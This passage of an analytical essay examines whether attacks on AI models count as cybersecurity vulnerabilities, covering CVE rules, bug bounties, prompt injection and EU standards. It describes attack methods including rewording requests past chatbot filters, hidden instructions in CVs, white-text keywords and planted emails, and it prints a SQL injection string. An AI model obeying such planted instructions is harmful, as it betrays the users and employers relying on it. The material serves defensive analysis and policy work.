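An analyst can confirm the coding error by opening the oversized file and watching the program crash. A single misread sign with a sticker on it is much weaker evidence, because the classifier also misreads 5% of ordinary signs in clear weather. Spring and colleagues suggest that an acceptable error rate could serve as a product's security policy, which an attacker violates by pushing errors above it. If the makers had set a limit of 40% errors under attack, a test showing 60% would confirm the report. Without a limit, the analyst would have nothing to compare the result with.

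The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in effect since 25 August 2026, define vulnerabilities to include conditions that allow a violation of a security policy. The organisations that assign CVE identifiers, often the makers of the affected products, may not accept or refuse a report solely because the product uses AI. AI was also in scope under an earlier version of the rules, according to notes from a workshop held by the CVE Program (2024).

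However, two other rules exclude many attacks on models:

- A physical attack usually isn't evidence of a vulnerability unless the product has a security feature, claim or policy that is meant to defend against it.
- Getting past an "inherently imperfect" detection technique usually doesn't count either, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or has a specific flaw in its implementation.

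The second rule would probably exclude a spammer who adds harmless words to an email, and a user who rewords a request until a chatbot's filter misses it. The first rule might exclude the sticker, although the sticker is on the sign, not the car. Neither rule clearly excludes an attack on Windows Hello, Microsoft's system for logging in by face or fingerprint, because its purpose is to keep other people out. OffSeq's *CVE-2025-26644* describes a medium-severity flaw that let an attacker impersonate a user by giving Windows Hello adversarial input.

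Both exclusions are recommendations, and under another rule, assigners who can't reach a clear decision should err on the side of giving an identifier. Two organisations could therefore reasonably treat the same report differently. The CVE Program (2025) reported "surprisingly mixed results" when its AI working group surveyed people on which AI problems should receive identifiers.

### What counts as one vulnerability

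Under the CVE rules, the main test for counting vulnerabilities separately is whether each can be fixed independently. A coding error that attackers can exploit with oversized files is one vulnerability, however many such files they could make, because one correction removes it.

By the same logic, the stickers that fool the classifier aren't separate vulnerabilities, since retraining changes how it responds to many of them at once. Assigning one identifier per model seems more sensible. But the weakness may come from the training method, in which case the makers of one model can't fully remove it.

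In a published note, CERT/CC warns that an attacker can cause arbitrary misclassifications in classifiers trained with gradient descent, the standard training method. Spring and colleagues concluded that the note qualified for an identifier under the CVE rules of the time. Because nobody knew a secure way to use gradient descent, the rules called for a single identifier, not one for each product. The 2026 rules keep that principle.

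A single identifier for almost every neural network would do little to help a hospital find out whether its X-ray reader is safe. It could also cause trouble in the United States, where rules require federal agencies to patch "known" vulnerabilities. This usually means those in a national database, which requires a CVE identifier for every entry. If gradient descent had one, an agency might be required to patch it even though no patch exists. Several people at CERT/CC thought problems of this kind would fit better in a catalogue of weakness types.

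MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) catalogues kinds of mistake, such as memory errors, while CVE records specific cases in particular products. One CWE entry, *CWE-1039*, covers products that use machine learning to recognise complex inputs but don't properly detect or handle inputs made to fool them. Its examples include altered road signs and jailbroken chatbots, though it treats jailbreaks and prompt injection as the same thing.

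MITRE, which maintains the catalogue, allows analysts to use the CWE-1039 entry only after careful review. It says this part of the catalogue lacks detail, perhaps because security researchers have done little to classify such weaknesses. Few records use the entry. cve.yack.one's *CWE-1039*, an unofficial index, shows three, including one in which a logged-in user of a program called Aidex could list other users' credentials. This count is a poor measure of how common attacks on models are, because it leaves out flaws that nobody reported or that analysts filed under another type.

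### Which versions are affected

A record for a coding error can state that versions up to 3.2 are vulnerable and version 3.3 is not. A company can then scan its computers for the vulnerable versions.

Vulnerabilities are harder to track in models than in ordinary software. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, a 2023 report by Micah Musser and colleagues on a workshop of security specialists, machine-learning researchers and lawyers, points out that some organisations keep updating a model with new data, so a vulnerability may soon disappear. Others adapt a central model separately for many devices, and an attack or defence that works on one copy may fail on another. If 40 companies adapted the same sign-reading model and a sticker fooled 31 of the adapted versions, the original model's version number wouldn't show which 31 were vulnerable.

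CVE records can represent some of this uncertainty. They can identify a product by date instead of version and mark it as "unknown" until someone has tested it. But somebody still has to run the attack on all 40 models. Spring and colleagues expected that simple scans wouldn't find vulnerable models and that organisations would have to track them largely by hand. Makers might also resist revealing which algorithms their products use.

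### Scoring severity

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw from 0 to 10 by how easy it is to exploit and how much harm it does in a "reasonable worst case". Spring and colleagues applied it to the gradient-descent note. They assumed an attacker could easily exploit the flaw over a network, without an account or help from a user. A wrong label might crash a car, so they rated the harm to integrity and availability as high. Even with no harm to confidentiality, the score came to 10.0.

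The result depends heavily on what the model is for. The table applies the formula from version 3.1 of CVSS to their case and to two invented ones, leaving the other ratings unchanged:

| | Spring and colleagues' case | Sticker on a stop sign | Holiday photo album |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How the attacker reaches the system | Network | Physical | Network |
| Harm spreads to other components | Yes | Yes | No |
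| Harm to integrity | High | High | Low |
| Harm to availability | High | High | None |
| Score | 10.0 | 7.3 | 5.3 |

Spring and colleagues doubt that a CVSS score of 10.0 is reasonable and suspect that the problem is CVSS itself, which critics also say fits medical devices and industrial control systems badly. An error in a shared software library is similarly hard to score, because one product may use the faulty function on untrusted files while another never calls it. A score is more useful for a particular product than for a training method, because the analyst knows what a wrong label can do in that product.

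### What a fix is

The developers fix the coding error by adding a check on image size. The oversized file no longer exploits the error, and the program should process ordinary images as before. They can confirm both with a few tests.

Retraining rarely has such a contained effect. Retraining the invented classifier, for example, helped against attacks but lowered accuracy in both kinds of weather. Musser and colleagues warn that retraining to remove a vulnerability can be expensive, can reduce performance on ordinary inputs, or may not be feasible.

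It can also be unclear whether a fix worked. Suppose a researcher reports 100 sticker designs that fool the classifier, and the makers add all 100 to the training data. The new version classifies them all correctly, but when the researcher repeats the search against it, he or she finds 95 different designs that fool it. The makers have fixed the reported examples but hardly changed the weakness. Under the CVE rules, an assigner may give what remains after an incomplete fix a new identifier or keep the old one. If the maker received a new identifier after each round, it could have a long list of "fixed" vulnerabilities and a model that was almost as easy to fool as before.

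A better test of the fix would measure the model's error rate under a new adaptive attack, in clear weather and in rain. Closing the vulnerability report would then require deciding which error rates are acceptable. Musser and colleagues expect that companies will more often keep using a vulnerable model and reduce the risk in other ways, and they know of no established process for weighing security against performance.

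MITRE's weakness entry lists several ways to reduce the risk. One is to pass a case to a person or a backup program when the model's confidence is unusual, which doesn't require fixing the model. Another is to transform inputs before the model receives them, but this deserves caution because the defences that used rounding and JPEG compression worked this way and were broken.

### Telling people about it

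Security researchers usually tell a product's maker about a flaw privately and give it time to prepare a patch before they publish. Spring and colleagues found that researchers who attack models tended to publish without warning anyone. When the weakness is in a training method, there may be no obvious company to warn and no patch to wait for. But when an attack targets a particular product, the maker can restrict access or add a check within days, so advance warning still protects people.

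Specialists disagree about whether AI needs its own process for reporting flaws. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) argues that flaws in models differ enough from software vulnerabilities to need a specialised approach. Participants in the workshop that Musser and colleagues describe thought existing processes were probably broad enough for many AI vulnerabilities, and that the differences didn't justify creating separate ones. But they warned companies against handing the work to existing security teams without extra training and resources. Some also thought AI vulnerabilities were in some respects more like algorithmic bias than software flaws, since AI vulnerabilities and bias can both result from poor data and design choices.

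Recent practice combines the two approaches. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* describes FLARE-AI, a website where anyone can report an AI flaw, whether or not it is a security vulnerability. The site produces a standard report and can send it to developers, government agencies or CERT/CC, which can issue CVE identifiers and notify the companies affected. Lauren McIlvenny, who advised the project, says that people often report an AI flaw to a single company without checking whether other products share it. Coordinators can check across products, even when nobody has a complete fix. This part of vulnerability handling seems well suited to models, because many companies build on the same few.

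### What bug bounties pay for

Companies that pay outsiders for reporting flaws, through schemes called bug bounties, have to decide which model failures belong with their security teams. They revise the rules often, so the terms below are those from the dates given:

- OpenAI's bounty of April 2023 excluded jailbreaks and harmful output, on the ground that these aren't separate bugs that the company can fix directly. It sent such reports to a form for feedback on model behaviour.
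- Microsoft's AI bounty, which opened in October 2023, excluded prompt attacks that affected only the attacker.
- Anthropic offered up to $15,000 in August 2024 for "universal" jailbreaks, which get past a model's restrictions on many topics. It ran this as a model safety bounty, separate from its programme for ordinary security flaws.
- Google's AI bounty of October 2025 sent jailbreaks and harmful content to feedback tools inside its products. But it covered prompt injection that harmed another user, for example by making Google Home unlock someone's door.

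Google and Microsoft classified attacks less by the technique used than by who was harmed. They treated a prompt that made a chatbot swear at its own user as a content problem, but treated the same kind of trick as a security problem if it worked on someone else's account. The EU's Code of Practice makes a similar division by putting jailbreaks under safety. Anthropic's bounty uses a security method, paying outsiders to attack the model, but the company doesn't call what they find a security vulnerability.

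### Why prompt injection isn't like SQL injection

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argued that the familiar comparison between prompt injection and SQL injection, one of the best-known attacks on websites, could lead developers to choose the wrong defences. The argument appears in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by an NCSC technical director who publishes as David C.

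SQL is a language for querying databases. Suppose a clinic's website looks up a patient by inserting whatever the visitor types into this command:

SELECT * FROM patients WHERE name = 'Smith'

If a visitor searching for a patient types Smith' OR 'a'='a instead of Smith, the quotation mark ends the name early and the rest becomes part of the database command. Since "a" always equals "a", the database returns every patient. A parameterised query fixes this by sending the command and the name separately, so the database treats the whole entry as a name, whatever it contains.

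A language model has no equivalent separation. It receives the developer's instructions and the outside material as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. In David C's example, a recruitment system asks a model to score a CV in which the applicant has hidden an instruction to approve her. Developers can label the CV as data and train the model to give it less weight. These steps make the attack harder, but they only influence the model's prediction. David C therefore thinks prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be.

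He prefers to describe a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program with special permissions that an attacker tricks into using them on the attacker's behalf. Developers can usually correct an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that they have to assume a language model will remain confusable. His main advice is to limit what happens when an attack succeeds:

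- Use ordinary code, not another language model, to restrict what the system can do.
- While a model is processing material from someone, give it no more permissions than that person would have.
- Keep records of the system's actions and watch for failed ones, since an attacker will probably need several attempts.
- Don't rely on blocking known phrases, because an attacker can always reword them.
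- If the remaining risk is unacceptable, don't use a language model for the task.

The email agent from earlier shows why permissions matter. Better training that halves each planted email's chance of working, from 1% to 0.5%, only lowers the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds from 63% to 39%. If the agent can't send attachments while it is handling outside email, none of the 100 emails can make it send out the salary file then. But it also can't send a brochure to a genuine customer who asks for one, unless a person approves the reply.

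David C treats prompt injection as a security problem. He compares the present with the years before about 2010, when developers had built SQL into many websites without protecting them. A decade of breaches followed before safer defaults became common. He worries that developers will wait for a similar fix for prompt injection and build unsafe systems in the meantime.

### Managing a weakness that has no patch

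Analysts can't agree on what to count, scores vary with how the model is used, and a fix may make something else worse. One could conclude from these difficulties that adversarial robustness isn't ordinary cybersecurity, which would favour the view that it is primarily a matter of model quality.

But the routine has never covered all of security. Spring and colleagues note that misconfigured file permissions are a common vulnerability that normally gets no CVE identifier. They also distinguish a fix, which removes the vulnerable code or retires the system, from a mitigation, which makes the flaw harder to exploit or less harmful. The standard advice for SMB, a file-sharing protocol, is to keep it off the open internet even when no new flaw is known. The CVE rules recommend assigning an identifier even when no fix exists. MD5, which computes short fingerprints of files, received one for a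 weakness in the algorithm itself.

These precedents show that an unpatchable weakness can still be a security problem, but not that the usual mitigations will be enough for neural networks. The earlier cases are easier. People could replace MD5 with a stronger method, and a company can put a file server behind a firewall. But a sign reader has to process signs that anyone can touch, and no replacement for neural networks is known to be free of the problem.

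The routine works better when a report describes something that somebody can change. A report that an agent can send confidential files while reading email from strangers can have an owner, a list of affected versions and a fix that a tester can check, while a report that the model is open to prompt injection will stay open indefinitely. For the car, the equivalent of the first report might be that the software accepts a speed-limit label even where its map shows a stop sign. The model's error rate under attack needs different treatment, in which the makers set a limit in advance and test the model again after each retraining. Security teams already handle other risks they can't eliminate this way, such as employees clicking on phishing links.

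## What the boundary changes in standards and certification

A company can set its own limit for a model's error rate under attack, but customers and regulators want to know whether the limit is strict enough and whether the product meets it. Standards and certificates are supposed to show both. In Europe, different groups of experts are writing the standards for robustness and for cybersecurity, and a cybersecurity certificate doesn't prove that a system is robust.

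### Who writes the European standards

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for AI Act standards. Their joint technical committee JTC 21 is responsible for AI, and JTC 13 for cybersecurity and data protection. In a 2023 ENISA report, Bezombes and colleagues described JTC 13 as dealing with cybersecurity in the narrow sense of protection against attacks, and JTC 21 as dealing with the broad sense, which includes robustness and data quality. They warned that AI and cybersecurity specialists might handle the same properties separately, for example in conformity assessment.

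The boundary now runs through the middle of JTC 21. Its working group on foundational and societal aspects is responsible for accuracy and robustness, and another, called "Joint standardization on Cybersecurity for AI systems", is responsible for cybersecurity. Their main drafts (marked "prEN", for a draft European standard) had reached very different stages by early December 2026:

| Subject | Document | Status |
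| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | prEN 18229-4 | Project began on 4 August 2026 |
| Robustness | prEN 18229-5 | Project began on 4 August 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Draft out in May 2026, public comments closed in Germany on 15 July |

DIN, the German standards body, gives the dates for robustness in its *AI trustworthiness framework*, for accuracy in a matching entry, and for cybersecurity in *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

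Robustness has moved more than once in the draft European AI standards. StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*, a call for experts, describes a single "trustworthiness framework" that was to answer five of the Commission's requests, on logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. JTC 21 later divided the framework into parts, and Part 2 (prEN 18229-2) was titled "Accuracy and robustness". By July 2026, Part 2 covered transparency instead, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg. One DIN entry still shows the old title above a summary of the transparency standard, so a company that looks up prEN 18229-2 for its robustness duties may be reading the wrong document.

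The cybersecurity standard could be finished soon. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), AI standards can, as an exceptional measure, skip the final vote if the consultation on the draft goes well. Comments from the consultation are then left for the next version. Even a published standard gives no presumption of conformity until the Official Journal cites it.

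Outsiders have trouble seeing what the standards say. Bezombes and colleagues found it almost impossible to see the contents of standards under development, and Tamponi and colleagues note that copyright restricts access to finished ones. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

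### The draft that tests adversarial examples

The adversarial tests are in the cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282, published for comment as CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). It is meant to support the cybersecurity paragraph of Article 15. For each kind of attack that the paragraph names, the draft has sections on how to prevent, detect, respond to and resolve the attack, and how to limit its effects. Its testing chapter covers the choice of attacks, test design, assumptions about what the attacker knows, red teaming and acceptance criteria.

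The draft covers only AI-specific cybersecurity, but conventional requirements, such as those for the server that runs the model, still apply. Because some techniques aren't mature enough for every system, the draft allows a provider that can't reasonably use one to choose an alternative and justify it in the technical documentation.

The draft goes further than the law in one respect. The cybersecurity paragraph of Article 15 mentions only technical solutions, but the draft's scope also includes organisational ones. An annex recommends some of these, but it is guidance, so a provider can meet the standard without following it.

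The scope keeps accidents out fairly clearly, but some of the definitions don't:

- An adversarial example is an input with a "small perturbation" that makes the system behave in a very different and unwanted way. The definition doesn't mention an attacker, so a speck of dust could qualify, while a large sticker might not.
- Model evasion does require an attacker, but the change can be of any size. This covers the large sticker.
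- A cybersecurity incident is an event that compromises or could compromise confidentiality, integrity or availability. The draft defines integrity as accuracy and completeness, so a wrong answer caused by dust might count as an incident.
- Direct prompt injection is an attack in which someone gives the system instructions that are contrary to its intended use. It doesn't matter whether that person has an account, so the recruiter who jailbreaks her employer's screening software would probably be covered.

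These overlaps are probably harmless in a test laboratory, because the tester chooses the inputs. They could matter more in a dispute over whether a provider should have recorded a failure as a cybersecurity incident.

### Robustness has methods but no requirements yet

The main international standards on robustness are the ISO/IEC 24029 series on neural networks. Part 1 is a technical report that gives background on existing methods, and Europe adopted it unchanged in December 2023 (CEN-CENELEC, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, 2023). Part 2 covers formal methods, which can prove, for example, that no change within a certain range will alter the network's label for an input. Part 3, still a draft (ISO/IEC, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*), covers statistical methods, which explore a network's possible inputs more widely. Part 5, a 2024 proposal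 listed by ISO/IEC, would extend the approach to other kinds of algorithm.

A provider could use these documents to measure how well a CV-screening program handles unusual layouts. But the documents only describe methods, so the provider couldn't use them to determine whether 780 correct answers out of 1,000 is enough.

Tamponi and colleagues mainly object in their 2025 critique that Part 1 is highly generic, and they doubt that one further part could give enough detail for every kind of system. A standard that applies to all sectors leaves each provider to choose its own tests and thresholds, so two providers could make very different choices and both claim to comply. Tamponi and colleagues propose general standards for shared principles and more specific standards that identify the risks in each field. They also propose a public repository of methods and benchmarks that providers could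 add to, which would keep the standards up to date.

Their criticism applies less to the cybersecurity draft, which at least starts from a list of attacks in the law. Article 15 has no such list for accidents, so whoever writes the robustness standard has to decide whether new scanners, bad weather, spelling mistakes and unusual accents all belong in one document.

They also have to decide whether to include attacks. Tamponi and colleagues note that the quality standard ISO/IEC 25059 lists unfamiliar, invalid and adversarial data as things a robust system may have to withstand. If the European standard does the same, providers will find requirements for adversarial examples in two places. If it follows Article 15, it will leave attacks to prEN 18282. DIN's entry for the project gives only a title, so the choice isn't yet public. JTC 21 doesn't have to follow ISO/IEC here. According to the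 European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024), JTC 21 turned down joint work with ISO/IEC on its trustworthiness and risk management standards because of Europe's particular needs.

### Security standards outside the AI Act

ISO/IEC also divides the work between two subcommittees. The AI subcommittee writes the 24029 series, and the security subcommittee is writing ISO/IEC 27090, which gives guidance on security threats to AI systems. ISO/IEC 27090 was still a draft in May 2026, when prEN 18282 used its definition of data poisoning.

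ETSI, the European standards body for telecommunications, has moved faster. Its EN 304 223 sets baseline cybersecurity requirements for AI systems that use deep neural networks, including generative AI. Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* (2026) reports that the standard has 13 principles across five phases, from design to the end of a system's life. It covers data poisoning and indirect prompt injection together with established security practice, which prEN 18282 keeps separate.

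ETSI is also planning a specification, TS 104 216, for assessing whether a system conforms to EN 304 223. The specification was still in development when the standard came out, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. It would let buyers ask for an assessment against the standard, but it wouldn't give providers a presumption of conformity with the AI Act, because the Commission addressed its request for AI Act standards to CEN and CENELEC. A company could follow all 13 principles in EN 304 223 and still have to show separately that it complies with Article 15 of the Act.

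### What a cybersecurity certificate proves under the AI Act

Article 42(2) of the AI Act lets a certificate under the Cybersecurity Act count towards Article 15. An invented program that ranks job applicants shows how this would work. Employers install it on their own computers, and it is high-risk because companies use it for recruitment. Its maker tests it on 1,000 CVs under each of three conditions and counts how often it agrees with a panel of recruiters about whom to interview:

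- Ordinary CVs: 930
- CVs photographed with a phone: 780
- CVs containing hidden instructions to the program: 520

The maker then applies for a certificate under the EUCC, the first scheme adopted under the Cybersecurity Act, which covers hardware and software products. The route has five steps:

1. The maker writes a "security target", a document that lists what the product protects, against which threats and by what means. This one covers logins, the encryption of stored CVs and software updates.
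2. A laboratory tests the product against the security target.
3. The product passes, and a certification body issues a certificate.
4. The Official Journal has to have published the reference, as Article 42(2) requires.
5. The law then presumes that the program meets the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, "in so far as" the certificate covers them, in the words reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 42.2*.

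The last condition greatly limits this certificate. The certificate covers logins, encryption and updates, so it doesn't show whether the product resists hidden instructions. The maker could ask for a wider security target that includes attacks on the model, but the laboratory would then need a suitable test and a pass mark. prEN 18282 might supply both once it is finished.

| What the maker has to show | Certificate for logins, encryption and updates | Wider certificate that includes attacks on the model |
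| --- | --- | --- |
| Protection against stolen passwords | Presumed | Presumed |
| Resistance to hidden instructions (520) | Unproved | Presumed, for the attacks covered |
| Resistance to poisoned training data | Unproved | Presumed, for the attacks covered |
| Performance on phone photographs (780) | Unproved | Unproved |
| Control of feedback loops, if it keeps learning | Unproved | Unproved |
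| Accuracy on ordinary CVs (930) | Unproved | Unproved |

Neither certificate helps with the last three rows, which concern accuracy and the robustness paragraph, Article 15(4). Article 42(2) refers only to the cybersecurity requirements, and Recital 122, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, adds that the certificate rule is "without prejudice" to robustness and accuracy. The European Commission's *Article 42*, which shows the text after the July 2026 amendments, still contains the rule.

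The Cybersecurity Act's broad definition of cybersecurity makes little difference here. Even if a certification scheme covered accidents such as a badly photographed CV, under Article 42(2) of the AI Act the certificate would count only towards that Act's cybersecurity requirements. The maker would still need evidence of robustness, although it could submit the same test results for both sets of requirements.

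The rule dates from the 2021 proposal. Casarosa (2022), in *Cybersecurity certification of Artificial Intelligence*, called that proposal a missed opportunity to coordinate the AI Act with the Cybersecurity Act. The example suggests some of the problem remains. Article 42(2) connects the two laws, but it doesn't specify which attacks on a model a certificate must cover, and the phrase "in so far as" leaves the provider and the regulator to work this out case by case.

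Certification also works poorly for models that change, because a laboratory tests one version and the maker may retrain the model a month later. Bezombes and colleagues point out that a system that keeps learning in use might need continuous testing and even continuous certification. In 2023 this was possible in principle, but researchers were still working out how to do it.

### The planned revision of the Cybersecurity Act

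The revision the Commission proposed in January 2026 would make certificates more useful as evidence. Help Net Security's *EU tightens cybersecurity rules for tech supply chains* (2026) reports that new schemes would take 12 months to develop by default, and that companies could use them voluntarily to show compliance with EU laws. Companies could also certify their "cybersecurity posture", meaning the security of the organisation as a whole.

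An organisational certificate would provide even less of the evidence that Article 15 requires. The maker of the recruitment program might have well-trained staff and an excellent plan for dealing with intruders, and its model would still misjudge 480 of the 1,000 CVs with hidden instructions.

The revision appears not to have become law by early December 2026. In mid-2026, Mondaq's *EU Cybersecurity Act 2 Advances Amid Member States’ Concerns Over EU Competence* said a political agreement was possible before the end of the year. Most of the dispute is about suppliers from outside the EU rather than certification. In late November, lawmakers dropped a power to designate a whole country as a cyber threat but kept the rest of the reform, according to *L’UE renonce à désigner la Chine comme menace cyber* on the French technology site Clubic. If the revision passes, it will repeal the law that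 Article 42(2) refers to, but EU laws that replace older ones normally carry such references over to the new law.

### The shortcut through the Cyber Resilience Act

The recruitment program has another route, through the Cyber Resilience Act. The Act excludes cars and medical devices, which have their own laws, so the sign reader and the X-ray reader can't use this route. According to Springlex's *Article 12 High-risk AI systems*, which reproduces the text, a high-risk AI system that falls under the Cyber Resilience Act is "deemed to comply" with the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 if it meets certain conditions. There are three:

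- The product has the security properties listed in Part I of Annex I, such as secure default settings and protection against unauthorised access.
- The maker handles vulnerabilities as Part II requires, for example by fixing them without delay and testing the product regularly.
- The maker's declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of cybersecurity that Article 15 requires.

The condition about the declaration means that the maker must address the model as well as logins and updates, because Article 15 names adversarial examples and data poisoning. Recital 77 of the AI Act supports this reading, as it says that the risk assessment for such a product should consider AI-specific vulnerabilities and gives those two attacks as examples.

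Part I requires a product to reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities, where the maker's risk assessment makes this requirement applicable. For ordinary software that usually means installing the available patches, but no patch fully removes the recruitment program's known weakness to hidden instructions. If every such weakness counted, it might be impossible to sell any program of this kind. It would be more workable to count a weakness only if an attacker can still do harm with it under practical conditions, once other safeguards are in place. The maker would then have a better case if a recruiter has to check each applicant's original CV before the program's ranking has any effect.

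Article 12 also leaves out accuracy and robustness. It begins with the same words, "without prejudice", so the maker still has to deal with the phone photographs under the AI Act.

The new standards for the Cyber Resilience Act will help with the first two conditions more than with the third. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* describes a general standard, published on 18 November 2026, for managing cybersecurity throughout a product's life. ETSI has also drafted 17 standards for particular products. Help Net Security's *17 draft Cyber Resilience Act standards are open for comment* (2026) mentions password managers, antivirus software, connected toys and wearables, none of which ranks job applicants.

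The AI Act's requirements for recruitment systems apply from 2 December 2027, but Article 12 applies only from 11 December, as Hannes Snellman's *Art. 12 CRA* notes. For nine days, a provider would have the duty but could not yet use Article 12 to meet it.

The Cyber Resilience Act is meant to avoid two separate inspections. A product that takes the Article 12 route normally goes through the AI Act's conformity assessment. Providers of recruitment software carry out this assessment themselves. An outside body that is competent under the AI Act can also check the security requirements if it meets the Cyber Resilience Act's conditions for such bodies. Some products that are especially important for security must instead go through the Cyber Resilience Act's stricter procedures.

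### Where an altered road sign belongs in the car standards

Carmakers have more experience of dividing this work. Both the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act leave vehicles largely to separate type-approval laws, and the industry has its own international standards for faults, for hazards without a fault, and for attacks:

- ISO 26262 covers hazards that arise when a car's electrical or electronic systems malfunction, for example when a failed chip corrupts the camera image.
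- ISO 21448 covers hazards in a car that is working as designed but whose design or performance isn't good enough for the situation. A camera that can't read signs in heavy rain is a typical case. The standard excludes the faults that ISO 26262 covers, and it excludes cybersecurity threats.
- ISO/SAE 21434 covers cybersecurity risks to a car's electronic systems, including their components and interfaces.
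- ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, covers safety risks from AI inside the car, whether they come from inadequate outputs, systematic errors or random hardware errors.

Suppose an attacker puts a sticker on a stop sign and the classifier reads it as a speed limit. ISO 26262 doesn't apply, because nothing in the car has malfunctioned. ISO 21448 covers ordinary road conditions that the classifier handles badly, so it would clearly apply if a fan had put the sticker there to advertise a band. But it excludes cybersecurity threats, and the attacker's sticker looks like one.

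The attack fits most naturally under ISO/SAE 21434, but that standard covers the car's electronics, and the sign isn't part of the car. An analyst can still apply it by starting from the camera and the classifier, which are part of the car. The thing to protect is the classifier's output, the harm is a car that drives through a junction, and the threat is someone who changes what the camera sees. The analyst then rates how serious the harm would be and how easily someone could carry out the attack, and both ratings could be high for a sticker.

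The stickered sign therefore falls under more than one standard. ISO/SAE 21434 covers the deliberate act. ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 cover the classifier's sensitivity to stickers as a performance problem whenever a sticker placed without malicious intent could trigger the same error.

| What happens | Where it mainly belongs |
| --- | --- |
| A failed chip corrupts the camera image | ISO 26262 |
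| Rain or a band's sticker hides part of the sign | ISO 21448, with ISO/PAS 8800 for the classifier |
| An intruder alters the image inside the car's network | ISO/SAE 21434 |
| An attacker's sticker fools the classifier | ISO/SAE 21434 for the attack, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 for the weakness |

The overlap gives some protection against a gap. If the security team thinks road signs are outside its scope, the safety team should still test signs with ordinary stickers on them. But those tests are unlikely to include a sticker designed to fool the classifier, so the two teams have to talk to each other. ISO 26262 has required companies to maintain communication between functional safety and cybersecurity since its 2018 edition.

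This arrangement works partly because one carmaker is responsible for the whole car and applies all the standards to it. Responsibility for recruitment software may be more divided, with one company training the model, another building the program around it and an employer choosing the settings.

### What it costs to divide the work

Assessors can miss a weakness even when they all follow the rules. For example, an applicant might hide keywords in her CV in white text so that a screening program ranks her higher. A robustness assessor excludes the trick because it's deliberate. An assessor who uses prEN 18282 might decide that the weakness isn't specific to AI, because the same trick would fool a simple keyword counter. A conventional security tester finds no stolen password or altered code. All three can pass the screening program even though the trick still puts the applicant at the top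 of the list.

Separate assessments can also pass different versions of a product. Suppose the maker retrains the recruitment program to resist hidden instructions, with these invented results out of 1,000:

| | Minimum | Version 3.0 | Version 3.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary CVs | 900 | 930 | 910 |
| Phone photographs | 750 | 780 | 710 |
| Hidden instructions | 700 | 520 | 760 |

A robustness assessor passes version 3.0 and a security assessor passes version 3.1. The maker has two favourable reports, but neither version meets all the minimum requirements. A buyer would notice only by comparing the version numbers.

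Separate assessments also duplicate work, because both assessors need the score on ordinary CVs for comparison. If each of the three tests costs €10,000, separate assessments cost €40,000 and a joint one costs €30,000. If the robustness standard also covers attacks, the separate total rises to €50,000. Governments can duplicate work too, so Bezombes and colleagues want the authorities under the AI Act and the Cybersecurity Act to coordinate.

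### What it costs to join it

A joint assessment needs people with both security and statistical skills. Someone good at breaking into servers may not notice that all the phone photographs in a test came from one expensive phone. A statistician would probably notice, but might test defences against hidden instructions with a few phrases that the program already recognises. Bezombes and colleagues found in 2023 that there were no standards for the skills and tools of the people who assess AI. Portail Qualité's list from July 2026 shows some progress, including a European draft on conformity assessment and a published standard for bodies that certify AI management systems, although auditing how a company manages AI takes different skills from attacking a model.

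Putting both subjects into one JTC 21 standard would also have caused delay. The cybersecurity draft was out for comment before the separate robustness project began, so providers would now be waiting for the robustness part. With separate standards, though, they may have to meet Article 15 with a cybersecurity standard and no robustness standard.

A single certificate can also mislead buyers. The program might keep skilled intruders out and still misjudge more than a fifth of the CVs that honest applicants photographed with their phones. An employer who sees a certificate marked "high", the top assurance level under the Cybersecurity Act, could easily think that the program ranks applicants well. Buyers could make this mistake with separate certificates too, but a joint one that covers "robustness and security" makes it much more likely unless it lists each result.

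On balance, separate standards look less risky than separate assessments. Experts in each field can write their own requirements, but the results must still apply to the same version of the product, and one person must be responsible for checking for risks that neither standard covers. The repository that Tamponi and colleagues propose could help with this if it listed accidents and attacks together for each kind of system. For recruitment software, an entry on "text that a recruiter can't see" could include both faulty file converters and keywords typed in white, and an assessor from either field would find it.
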